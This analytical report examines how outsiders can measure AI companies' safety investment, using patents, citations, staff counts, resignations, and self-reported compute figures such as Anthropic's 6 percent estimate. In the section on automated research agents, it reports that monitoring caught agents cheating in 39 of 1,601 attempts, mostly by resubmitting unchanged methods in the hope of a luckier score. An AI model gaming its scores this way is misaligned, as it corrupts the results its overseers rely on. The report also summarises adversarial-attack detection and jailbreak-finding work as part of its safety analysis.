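If a company applies in January 2025 to patent a filter that keeps a model from answering dangerous requests, outsiders might not see the application until July 2026. *An Explosion of GenAI Patent Filings* (Loeb & Loeb, 2026) puts the delay before publication at up to 18 months in the United States and many other countries. The patent itself might not follow until 2027 or later, because an examiner compares the invention with earlier ones and may ask the company to narrow its claims. An American applicant that isn't seeking protection abroad can also ask the patent office not to publish the application, in which case outsiders see the invention only if the office grants the patent.

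Because patent applications are published after an 18-month delay, a count made in December 2026 is complete only up to about June 2025. The Japanese technology investor SoftBank is an extreme example of what such a count can miss. According to *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, a report by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, SoftBank had 2,985 generative AI patent families (groups of filings on the same invention) by the end of 2025. SoftBank filed virtually all of them in 2023, but they were not published until 2025, so a count made in 2024 would have missed almost all of them. They make up about 5 percent of the 56,000 generative AI families that Loeb & Loeb report worldwide for 2024 and 2025, so one company's filing decision can noticeably change a global total.

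Counting granted patents instead of applications also changes the mix of subjects. The patent data company IFI Claims found 209,518 AI patent applications worldwide in 2025 and 107,279 grants. Generative AI accounted for 23 percent of the applications, according to IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (2026), but 16 percent of patents, according to Axios. A lower share of patents is normal for a young field, because many of its applications are still awaiting a decision. But agents accounted for 9 percent of applications and 15 percent of patents, so delay can't explain both results. An analyst who switched between applications and grants partway through a chart could easily mistake the switch for a change in research.

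### Finding the safety patents

Analysts usually begin with patent classes. Ahmed and colleagues chose their 1,771 companies using a class for "computer systems based on specific computational models", but left out quantum computing. Like other patent classes, this one does not separate safety inventions from other inventions. It can also miss safety inventions, for example if examiners classify a misuse filter as network security.

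Keywords are a better guide to an invention's purpose, but they are unreliable too. GreyB's *Anthropic Patents*, a page by a patent research company, lists 39 patents and applications under Anthropic's name, none with "safety" or "alignment" in its title. Searching the titles for "adversarial" finds five. Four concern adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to make a model fail, but the fifth is about keeping training data confidential. It matches only because it uses a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that compete during training. The same search misses a German filing on resisting attacks because its translated title uses "opponent" instead of "adversarial".

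Patent law makes the wording even less reliable. In the United States nobody can patent an abstract idea, and since the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank*, carrying out such an idea on an ordinary computer has not been enough to make it patentable. Lawyers therefore have a reason to present software as a technical improvement. An application for a method that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous advice may describe it as a more accurate way of routing requests, so a search for safety terms would miss it.

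Patents also reflect some kinds of safety work better than others. *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (2023) found 164 papers but only 28 patents. Governance was a theme of 57 percent of the papers and 21 percent of the patents. Explainability, which a company can build into a product, was a theme of 25 percent of the papers and 46 percent of the patents. The sample of patents is tiny, but chance alone is unlikely to explain differences this large. Moving staff from explainability to internal governance could therefore lower a company's patent count.

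The choice of definition matters most for privacy, which was a theme of 14 percent of the patents in that review. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) cites a much higher figure of 63 percent as of April 2022, from a Chinese research academy, along with 10 percent for interpretability and 6 percent for fairness. The paper describes these as shares of all AI patents worldwide, which would leave only about a fifth for everything else. They are more likely to be shares of patents on trustworthy AI. If so, counting privacy as safety would nearly triple the number of safety patents.

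Companies often apply to patent one invention in several countries, and those applications form a patent family. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025) and GreyB both find 18 families in Anthropic's portfolio, but Lumenci counts 61 patents and applications and GreyB 39. Lumenci includes filings in China, Japan and Britain that are missing from GreyB's list, as well as nine abandoned or withdrawn applications. The number of families is the better measure of research, because a company can raise the total number of patents and applications by filing old inventions in more countries.

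Some analysts go further and count only patent families with filings in at least two countries, reasoning that companies pay for foreign protection when an invention matters. This rule would exclude almost all patent families in this field. Foley & Lardner's *Global AI Patent Surge* (2026), a law firm's summary of WIPO's data, puts international families at about 9 percent of generative AI filings in 2025. Chinese applicants mostly file at home, and many portfolios are too new to include foreign filings.

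The last step is to search by owner. A large company may hold patents under several names, as Alphabet does with Google and DeepMind, so a search for one name can miss the rest. Patents can also be sold. ITPro's *Google acquires 217 IBM patents* reports that Google acquired 188 patents and 29 pending applications from IBM in the last week of 2011. The deal was discovered through the US patent office's assignment database, which records transfers of ownership. Counting patents by current owner would attribute IBM's research on subjects such as data caching and videoconferencing to Google.

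### Who did the research behind Anthropic's patents

Lumenci had found 61 patent filings in Anthropic's portfolio by September 2025, and it classes 60 as acquired and one as originally Anthropic's.

One of the acquired inventions concerns safety directly. An attacker can make a neural network misread a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. IBM's patent *Detecting adversarial attacks through decoy training* (2022) covers a way to catch such attacks. Developers generate decoys from the ordinary training data and train the network on both. When someone submits an altered input, the network tends to classify it as a decoy, and a final processing step can flag the attack. According to the patent's summary, the method raises few false alarms, detects unfamiliar attacks and works even against attackers who know the network's inner workings.

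IBM owned the patent when it came out on November 15, 2022. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks through Decoy Training*, a later application by Stoecklin, Araujo and colleagues, describes the same method. GreyB now lists two American patents with this title, both under Anthropic, so which company gets credit depends on how the analyst counts them.

| What the analyst counts | IBM | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
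| Inventions, by original owner | 1 | 0 |
| Inventions, by current owner | 0 | 1 |
| American patents, by current owner | 0 | 2 |

Only the first row shows who paid for the research. The patent is good evidence that IBM once worked on making models robust, but not that Anthropic did. Any money Anthropic paid for the patent bought legal rights and did not fund new safety research.

Judging by their titles, six of the 18 patent families in the whole portfolio concern safety or responsible AI in a broad sense: two are about adversarial attacks, two about keeping data private during training, one about statistical bias and one about explaining a system's output. The rest cover subjects such as speech recognition, document processing and agents that operate software. It would be the same mistake to conclude that a third of Anthropic's inventions are about safety, because 22 of the 39 filings on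 GreyB's list date from 2017 to 2020, and Anthropic did not exist until 2021. GreyB suggests that a peak of 12 filings in 2020 reflects a strong push in innovation, and that the company may then have turned to developing existing technology. The age of the patents Anthropic acquired is a much simpler explanation for the peak and the drop that followed.

Anthropic's inventions are thus almost absent from the patent record, although the company has published dozens of safety papers. Some applications may have been pending, since in September 2025 Lumenci could have missed any filed as far back as March 2024. Some of Anthropic's reasons for holding patents also have little to do with research. MLex's *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* reports that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the biotechnology company Genentech have set up a shared commons for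 foundational AI patents to reduce legal disputes and speed up development. Members may file more patents to contribute, or fewer because they worry less about lawsuits, so a change in their filings after they join will be hard to interpret.

Foley & Lardner credit Alphabet, Google's parent company, with 1,083 generative AI patent families, the most of any American owner. The figure covers generative AI for every purpose and doesn't count safety inventions separately. It is also an unreliable guide to the amount of research, since SoftBank has almost three times as many families.

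To count OpenAI's patents, an analyst would have to search the patent office's ownership records under every name the company uses. A low total would not mean much. Lily Iacurci of IFI Claims, quoted by IPWatchdog, says some AI companies hold large portfolios, some hold a few defensive patents, and others rely more on trade secrets. These differences would distort any comparison between OpenAI and its rivals.

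### Patents that cite responsible AI research

Ahmed and colleagues measured how often patents of any kind cite research on responsible AI, which avoided the problem of identifying safety patents. Patents list earlier work related to the invention, so a citation is some evidence that a company has used the research. The team used a database of 32.7 million citations of scientific papers in 2.9 million American patents. They looked separately at 141,770 AI patents from 1985 to 2018. The table gives the number of different papers that at least one patent cited.

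| Papers and patents | Responsible AI papers cited | Conventional AI papers cited | Responsible AI papers per 100 conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company papers, all patents | 88 | 7,532 | 1.2 |
| University papers, all patents | 396 | 15,236 | 2.6 |
| Company papers, AI patents only | 3 | 1,438 | 0.2 |
| University papers, AI patents only | 17 | 1,949 | 0.9 |

Patents cited 86 company papers on conventional AI for every one on responsible AI. Companies wrote far fewer papers on responsible AI, so this ratio alone doesn't show that they hardly use such research in their products. If they wrote 1.2 papers on responsible AI for every 100 on conventional AI, patents cited both kinds at the same rate. Ahmed and colleagues use 2.5 per 100 as a reference line when they compare organisations. At that level, a responsible AI paper would have been a bit less than half as likely to be cited as a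 conventional one.

Their sample sizes allow another rough estimate. Their classifier found 391 responsible AI papers by company authors alone, and they added 160 from specialised conferences and 3,311 from a keyword search. The corresponding figures for universities are 10,408, 802 and 30,326.

| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI papers available to cite | about 3,900 | about 41,500 |
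| Responsible AI papers that patents cited | 88 | 396 |
| Share cited | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Share cited among papers on all subjects | 5.1% | 2.9% |

The true rates could be higher or lower. The totals leave out papers the classifier found that companies and universities wrote together, which makes the rates too high, but they also include papers that only contain a keyword, which has the opposite effect. The last row covers all of science, including fields with much closer ties to patents than AI. Still, both estimates point to a real gap that is far smaller than 86 to 1.

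Part of the remaining gap comes from timing, because responsible AI is a young field and its papers have had less time to attract citations. Ahmed and colleagues could also count citations only in granted patents, so they missed those in pending applications. They acknowledge that these delays may lead them to underestimate how much companies use the research, but point out that AI patents do cite some recent papers on other subjects.

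Even given that reply, the figure of three papers for AI patents is weak evidence of how companies use responsible AI research today. The patent set ends in 2018, which is also the first year of the data from responsible AI conferences, so the patents could hardly have cited a literature that was only starting to appear.

A total of 246 patents cited the 88 company papers, but those patents may have had any purpose. Some were clearly relevant to safety. For example, IBM's patent on detecting unintended bias in chatbots cites several responsible AI papers, including one on the ethical challenges of dialogue systems. But a patent on an ordinary product can cite a fairness paper in passing, and a patent on resisting attacks may cite only papers that the classifier labeled as conventional AI. The number of citing patents could therefore be higher or lower than the number of safety patents.

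IBM, Microsoft and Google cited responsible AI papers most often, and they were also among the companies that published most on the subject. Ahmed and colleagues see this as consistent with absorptive capacity, the idea that a company has to do its own research to make use of other people's. That may be right, but these companies also own so many patents that they would probably rank near the top for citations to almost any branch of computer science. Dividing each company's citations to responsible AI by its citations to all AI research would be a better test.

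### Whether code fills the gap

Companies can also adopt safety research by using software that researchers give away. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (2024), by Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia of Nokia Bell Labs, traces responsible AI papers from 2015 to 2022 into American patents and into code repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share software.

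To find papers on responsible AI, the researchers started with 174,705 papers from AI and neighbouring fields. They chose 25 keywords, based mainly on a risk framework from NIST, the American standards agency, and used a language model to score how closely each abstract matched a keyword. They kept the 1,747 papers that scored above the 99th percentile. Because this cut-off always keeps 1 percent of the starting set, the number is not an estimate of how much responsible AI research exists. A 95th-percentile cut-off, which they considered too loose, would have kept about 8,700.

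Of the 1,747 papers, 557 were about fairness, 538 about privacy, 318 about accountability, 219 about explainability and 115 about sustainability. The researchers dropped "robustness" from their keywords because AI papers use the word loosely. That was sensible for their purpose, but it excluded one of the topics closest to frontier safety, which is also the topic of the decoy patent.

Septiandri and colleagues found that few of the papers reached patents or repositories, and that those that did were highly cited. Research took about one year to reach a repository and up to eight years to reach a patent. The 2023 literature review reports an even longer delay of 10.5 years before research on human-computer interaction appears in a patent application. These delays make patent citations nearly useless for following current safety work. More than 90 percent of the safety papers that three leading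 machine learning conferences have accepted since 2019 appeared in 2024 or later. If these papers take eight years to influence patents, the effect will be hard to see before 2032.

Code can therefore show some uptake much earlier, including uptake that patents would never record. IBM's open-source bias toolkit, AI Fairness 360, includes more than 70 fairness measures, which another company can build into its products without filing a patent or citing a paper.

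But a link between a paper and a repository is weak evidence that others use the research. Septiandri and colleagues took their links from Papers With Code, a website that matched papers with software, and the software may be the authors' own. In that case, the repository shows only that the authors released their code. To learn whether anyone uses it, someone would have to check downloads or other programs that depend on it. Linked code is also common, since most empirical papers at leading AI conferences now come with it. And the code that matters most for estimating a company's safety investment, the software that tests and monitors its own models, is usually private.

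Companies' reasons for patenting can change as well. Septiandri and colleagues note that IBM stopped making patent leadership a priority in 2020. IBM is one of the companies whose patents cite responsible AI research most, so this change alone could make the whole industry seem to be losing interest in the subject.

Some safety work appears in neither patents nor code. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of Salesforce, which set up an Office of Ethical and Humane Use in 2018 and has its product teams think through the possible consequences of what they build. The software company SAP has a steering committee and an outside advisory panel on AI ethics, and has been certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Such work mainly takes employees' time.

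## Safety staff, hiring and departures

Staff records can show safety work that never becomes a paper or a patent, because the company still employs the people who do it. Outsiders can't see the payroll, so they estimate a company's safety headcount from employees' online profiles, job advertisements, the company's web pages and the names on its research papers.

These sources don't all describe the same quantity. A headcount can estimate the staff time in safety investment only if it covers the people a company employs. Hires and departures change that number, and a vacancy is only a plan to change it. For a safety team over one year:

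staff at the end = staff at the start + hires + transfers in − departures − transfers out

Suppose a team starts the year with 50 people and hires 20, while 8 leave the company and 4 move to other teams. It ends the year with 58, up 16 percent. An analyst who saw only the hires would report growth of 40 percent, and one who saw only news of departures would report that the team was shrinking.

### What each source misses

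| Source | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Professional profiles | People's past and present employers, with dates | Employees without a profile, entries nobody has updated, and safety work behind a general title such as "research engineer" |
| Job advertisements | Posts the company wants to fill | Existing staff, internal transfers and people hired without an advertisement |
| Team pages | People the company presents as its safety team | Anyone the company leaves out, and safety work in other teams |
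| Author lists | People who contributed to published research | Staff who test models, enforce rules or work on unpublished projects |

Author lists need interpretation when used to count safety staff. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that carry out safety research. Kirchner works at Anthropic and Wen at the University of California, Berkeley, while Chen lists both Anthropic and its fellowship programme as affiliations. An analyst could credit Anthropic with one safety employee or two, depending on whether a fellow counts as staff. The acknowledgements also list ten people who commented on the paper, but not where they work.

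None of these sources captures contract workers well. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found 27 vacancies at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for work on human data, such as labelling examples for training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had no dedicated vacancies for this work. According to the paper, other companies tend to outsource it or hire for it less visibly. If two companies pay for the same amount of labelling to teach their models to refuse dangerous requests, the one that hires its own labellers will seem to employ more safety staff.

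### What vacancies can show

Denain and Hutcheson collected their data from the careers pages of leading AI companies in early March 2026. Research made up 12 percent of openings at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. Sales and related work made up 31 percent at Anthropic and 28 percent at OpenAI, up from 17 and 18 percent a year earlier. The researchers did not separate safety from other research, but the number of safety openings at each company must be small. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3 percent of its total, which implies about 700 openings, only about 50 of them in research of any kind.

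Growth in sales hiring can make safety hiring appear to shrink. At Anthropic, non-sales roles fell from 83 to 69 percent of vacancies. If safety had kept the same share of those roles, its share of all vacancies would have fallen by about a sixth, for example from 6 to 5 percent, even if the company was advertising more safety posts than before.

The number of vacancies also depends on how long they stay open. A company that advertises five safety posts a month and fills each in two months will have about ten open at any time. If suitable candidates become scarce and each post takes four months to fill, it will have about 20 open, although it is no more eager to hire. Denain and Hutcheson add that one advertisement might lead to one hire, ten or none, and that a team with 20 vacancies could be large and growing or have no members yet.

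Job advertisements are more useful for learning what a company wants to work on. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter post, sorts vacancies by research area and finds that Anthropic's research roles concentrate on understanding what happens inside models. That fits the company's many papers on interpretability. But a company advertises for skills it lacks, so one with a large, settled interpretability team might have no vacancies in the field.

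### Olson's estimate for four companies

The best-known estimate of safety staffing comes from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. She wrote in March that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. She called her figures "a rough estimate" and compared investment in safety roles to a rounding error beside the money going into more powerful systems.

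The circulating figures come from accounts of Olson's column. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a page on an anonymous website, Olson counted about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3.4 percent of the more than 11,000 people the four companies employ. Mentat also warns that the column doesn't define "safety" or disclose how the staff were counted. The total might include alignment researchers, policy staff and people who enforce rules against misuse, or only some of these groups.

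The average of 3.4 percent also covers companies that differ widely. Mentat gives about 200 safety staff for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. If both figures belong to the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have only about 170 between them, and OpenAI employs more than half of the total. The average therefore doesn't show the share at any single company. It is reasonable evidence that full-time safety staff were a small minority in early 2026, but without a definition and a list of who was counted, nobody can use it to rank the companies or measure a later change.

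If safety staff use fewer chips than their colleagues, safety's share of a company's spending will be lower than its share of staff.

The share of employees who work on safety depends as much on the size of the whole workforce as on the number of safety staff. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce, to 8,000, by the end of the year. If the company had 4,500 employees in March and 200 of them worked on safety, the share would be 4.4 percent. If it then grew to 8,000 without adding safety staff, the share would fall to 2.5 percent, even if the amount of safety work stayed the same. It would need about 356 safety staff to keep the share constant.

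Anthropic has grown even faster. Fortune reports that it went from fewer than 200 employees in late 2023 to about 2,300, and that it was hiring large numbers of salespeople and customer support engineers. Google DeepMind needs few such people because Google's existing sales organisation sells its Gemini models, so the two companies' shares of safety staff are hard to compare. A company with 100 safety staff among 2,000 employees has a share of 5 percent. If 600 of its employees were salespeople and worked for a parent company instead, the share would be 7.1 percent. Dividing by research and engineering staff would be fairer, but outsiders would have to estimate that number too.

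### A headcount based on research output

In September 2025, another analyst estimated that AI safety work worldwide made up the equivalent of 1,100 full-time jobs, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 were in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy, governance and advocacy. The analyst found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated the number of staff at each from its website.

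The list of technical researchers has 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. A second list adds ten governance staff at OpenAI and ten at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's total of 25 is an eighth of the 200 that Mentat reports for it six months later. Hiring could explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from different definitions of safety staff.

A reader asked why the numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were so low. The analyst explained that one approach had been to estimate how many people worked on safety from companies' research agendas and published work. The count was meant to cover teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and the analyst acknowledged that it could miss many employees who sometimes work on safety.

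A headcount estimated from the number of papers a company publishes can't independently confirm the paper count, because one is calculated from the other. For example, an analyst who assumes that each safety researcher produces two papers a year would infer 30 researchers from 60 safety papers published in a year. If the company then kept half of its safety research secret and published only 30 papers the next year, the estimate would fall to 15 researchers. Both measures would suggest that the company had cut its safety work in half, even though it still employed the same 30 people.

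Estimates based on research agendas have a similar problem. A long, ambitious agenda may make a company's team seem large, even if only a few people wrote it and most of the projects have not begun. A staff list or payroll record would be a proper check on a paper count, since neither depends on what the company publishes.

Comments from people at the listed organisations give some idea of the errors. The analyst credited Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI with ten technical staff, but one of its researchers put the number at about 18. The governance list included 25 people from Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but an employee thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the risks of very advanced AI. These errors may partly cancel in a worldwide total, but they won't in an estimate for one company.

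The analyst also estimated that the number of technical safety staff grew by 21 percent a year. But the published list gives only one headcount for each organisation, along with the year it began. The list can show that new organisations have joined the field, but not whether the safety team at OpenAI or Google DeepMind has grown.

### One company, several headcounts

A hypothetical company of 2,000 employees illustrates how the definition of safety staff affects the count. It has 50 alignment researchers, 70 people who protect its models and computers from theft and attack, and 80 who investigate misuse by customers. Another 150 engineers each spend one day a week on safety, equivalent to 30 full-time staff.

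| Who counts as safety staff | Number | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 50 | 2.5% |
| Adding security staff | 120 | 6.0% |
| Adding misuse investigators | 200 | 10.0% |
| Adding part-time contributors, by hours worked | 230 | 11.5% |
| Adding part-time contributors, one person each | 350 | 17.5% |

The highest share is seven times the lowest, which is close to the eightfold gap between the two estimates for OpenAI. Counting part-time contributors by hours gives the better estimate of investment, because it measures staff time. But those hours are the hardest to find, since an engineer's profile won't show how much time she spent on safety and the company may not record it either.

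Misuse work grows with the number of customers, so including it in the count can also produce a misleading trend. If the invented company doubles its team of misuse investigators to 160 and adds no alignment researchers, the total in the third row rises by 40 percent, from 200 to 280.

### Departures and closed teams

News reports of departures are often the most detailed public information about a safety team, but they cover an unrepresentative set of events. Journalists report when a well-known researcher resigns in protest, but seldom when a company hires a replacement. Larger teams also have more departures. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, a team of 50 loses five people and a team of 200 loses 20, so journalists have four times as many departures to report from the larger team.

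In February 2026, *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly resigned within the same week. One was Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research since the team began. *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing* (Intelligibberish, 2026) lists defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism among his projects. Sharma's letter is more informative than the change in headcount, since Anthropic lost one person and could appoint a successor. He wrote that he had seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". This testimony comes from someone who knew how the company made decisions. It is relevant to how much influence safety staff have, which headcount doesn't measure, but it doesn't show whether the team's budget rose or fell.

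The same month, OpenAI closed its mission alignment team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company transferred all seven employees to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist". The transfers did not reduce OpenAI's total staff, but whether they reduced its safety staff depends on the seven employees' work before and after the move.

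Accounts of the team's purpose differ. Platformer says its job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. Data Phoenix, a news site, says the team helped explain that mission to employees and the public, and also checked whether the company's internal operations were consistent with it. TechCrunch's report exists in two versions. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) opens with the company's description of work to keep its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Ftrain, a website, quotes a different version from the same web address, which says the team communicated the company's mission.

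An analyst who searched for "alignment" in team names would probably have counted all seven people and then recorded their transfer as a cut. That cut would appear to be 3.5 percent if the analyst started from a safety staff of 200, but nearly half if they started from the 15 technical researchers in the September 2025 estimate.

A later case shows that outsiders may not be able to tell whether a team has closed. OpenAI's Preparedness team assesses whether new models could cause catastrophic harm. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the team in July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) described the move as part of a restructuring. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained. Both sides could be describing the same reorganisation,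 since a company can move most of a team's members elsewhere and keep the name. If the members continue the same assessments in other departments, the amount of safety work stays the same, although it may become harder to coordinate and easier for managers to overrule. If they move to product work, the company has cut its safety investment even though nobody has resigned.

The resignation that drew the most attention in 2026 was that of Jacob Coxon, a capabilities researcher at Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He announced in September that he had left, in a message that received 159 million views, according to *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026). *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) describes him as alarmed by what he had seen in three years of work at AI companies. Because he did not work in a safety post, his departure,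 if anything, slightly raised safety's share of Anthropic's research staff.

David Robinson, whose resignation from OpenAI was reported in October, was on a safety team and had led its work on transparency. In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that Robinson later argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants.

Some safety staff who leave one company join another. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) described a "one-sided talent war" in Anthropic's favour. When a safety researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, OpenAI's safety effort shrinks and Anthropic's grows, but the industry employs as many safety researchers as before. Counting departures across companies without counting new hires would make these moves look like an industry-wide decline in safety staff.

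### When AI agents do the research

Headcounts were a fair guide to research effort as long as people did the research. Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could take over part of it. They chose ten common faults in language models, including deception and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users who are wrong). For each fault, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a way to train the fault out of a small model and wrote the code. Another AI system checked the code for rule-breaking, and the agent then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent used the scores to choose its next attempt.

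The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in safety research to propose methods for seven of the ten faults, giving each up to eight hours. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues estimated that an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. At those rates, running five agents for the full 48 hours costs $960, the same as 6.4 hours of one researcher's time. The chips for training the small models cost extra.

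The comparison was unequal. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited from luck in the scoring. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time and resources. The result shows that a company can buy a useful amount of safety research without hiring anyone, but these limits mean it can't be used to calculate how many employees a given number of agents would equal.

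A second experiment was closer to a company's ordinary work. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. The agent tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best scored 65 percent on an automated test of the ten faults, while the released model, with its full alignment training, scored 72 percent. The test covers only those faults, so the agent had not replaced the whole alignment programme.

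If AI agents that run experiments become common, safety teams of the same size could do very different amounts of work. Suppose a safety team of 20 starts using agents that run as many experiments as the team already did, doubling its experimental output. If the company then moves ten people to product work and the agents make up for them, staff records will show a 50 percent cut in safety staff, even though the team still runs twice as many experiments as it did originally.

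As with paper counts, using safety's share of staff instead corrects for this only if agents help safety and capabilities research equally, and they may help capabilities research more. Chen and colleagues' agents need a score to improve, and the researchers expect feedback to be easier to get for capabilities than for the harder problems in alignment, some of which may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. If so, each capabilities researcher could direct more automated work than each safety researcher, and safety's share of staff would overstate its share of the research.

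People still have to decide which faults matter, build the tests and check the agents' conduct. Monitoring found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. A team could therefore employ fewer people to run experiments and more to supervise them, under the same job titles. Spending on experiments would shift from wages to computing power, which staff records don't cover.

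## What AI companies report about their own safety spending

A company can use its payroll, accounts and computing logs to report what its safety work costs, including the experiments that staff records miss. A good self-report would therefore be more useful than any estimate from papers, patents or headcounts. How far to trust it depends largely on what happens to the company if the report is false.

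| Kind of self-report | What backs it |
|---|---|
| Promise of future spending | The company's reputation |
| Figure published voluntarily | The company's reputation, and internal records that outsiders can't see |
| Answer to a survey | The same, although an outsider chose the question |
| Statement in a legal filing | Investors or regulators can take the company to court |
| Figure that outsiders have checked | The outsiders' own inspection of internal records |

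A well-supported statement is more likely to be true, but it may still have little to do with spending. Anthropic's estimate of its safety compute directly measures an input, but it is only a voluntary disclosure. Outsiders have most closely examined the company's claims about risk rather than spending.

### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to this work over the next four years.

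Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then spoke to about half a dozen people familiar with the team. They said its compute had never come close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

After Leike resigned, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had more to do. That summer, after a group of US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the promise, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. OpenAI told the senators that it had never meant the promise for one team alone.

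Fortune's report and OpenAI's answer could both be accurate. If the Superalignment team used 3 percent of the compute and safety work elsewhere in the company used 17 percent, OpenAI would have refused the team's requests and still kept the broader promise. But in the original announcement, OpenAI promised the compute for work on controlling superintelligent systems, which excludes most routine safety work on current products. The broader promise was much easier to keep, and only figures for the whole company could show whether OpenAI kept it.

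The promise was also smaller than it might have sounded, because it covered a fifth of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" rather than a fifth of all future compute. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023, set 20 aside for safety and then doubled its total capacity every year. Those 20 units would be 10 percent of the total after one year, 5 percent after two and 1.25 percent after four. If the 20 units were instead a budget to use up over the four years, safety would get an average of only 5 units a year.

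Anthropic has made some promises about results instead of resources. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 for finding jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safeguards. By January 1, 2027, it wanted an internal method that found jailbreaks in its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic declared the goal complete on October 6, 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

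Anthropic's promise had a clearer test than OpenAI's, although Anthropic judged the result itself. The promise doesn't show how much Anthropic spends on safety. An automated system may cost less than paying hundreds of outsiders, so Anthropic could keep such a promise while its safety budget fell.

### Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its AI R&D compute went to safety between July 13 and July 20. It published the figure along with measures of how much research AI systems carry out and how well people oversee them. Wheatley reports that the estimate came days after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on leading AI companies to coordinate a slowdown.

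Anthropic used a narrow definition of safety. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, the company left out work that improves both safety and capabilities. It also left out the separate compute that runs its safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic therefore called the estimate conservative.

Anthropic treats dual-purpose work the same way Dean and Larsen do in their proposed disclosures, and this choice could greatly affect safety's reported share. If another 10 percent of R&D compute went to training that made models both safer and more useful, counting that training as safety work would raise safety's share from 6 to 16 percent. Anthropic is probably right that 6 percent is a low estimate of the compute that benefits safety, but it is less clear that it is a low estimate of the compute used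 *for the sake of* safety, because Anthropic would do much of the dual-purpose work anyway.

Anthropic also warned that safety research often needs less compute than training the most capable models, so the share doesn't measure the company's whole safety effort. For example, the automated checks it uses to monitor AI agents flag about 100,000 transcripts of their work each week for a closer look. About 50 of the most serious go to human reviewers, whose time costs money but uses almost no compute.

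Accounts of the release disagree about what another figure, 12 percent, measures. EconoTimes reports it as the share of R&D compute that went to AI-driven research of all kinds, which would have no bearing on safety investment. IT之家 reports it as safety's share within AI-driven research. That would be twice safety's share of R&D overall, and would mean that AI agents were not working mainly on capabilities at safety's expense. One use Anthropic suggested for these measurements, limiting the compute available to AI research agents, fits EconoTimes's reading but doesn't settle the matter. Neither reading changes the 6 percent estimate.

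### What one week can show

Data from a single week can show that safety's share of R&D compute was neither close to zero nor close to half, at least under Anthropic's definition, but not what the share was over a year, because large training runs come and go. Suppose safety gets 10 percent in most weeks but only 2 percent during large runs, which take up a third of the year. The yearly average would be about 7 percent, but no single week would show that figure.

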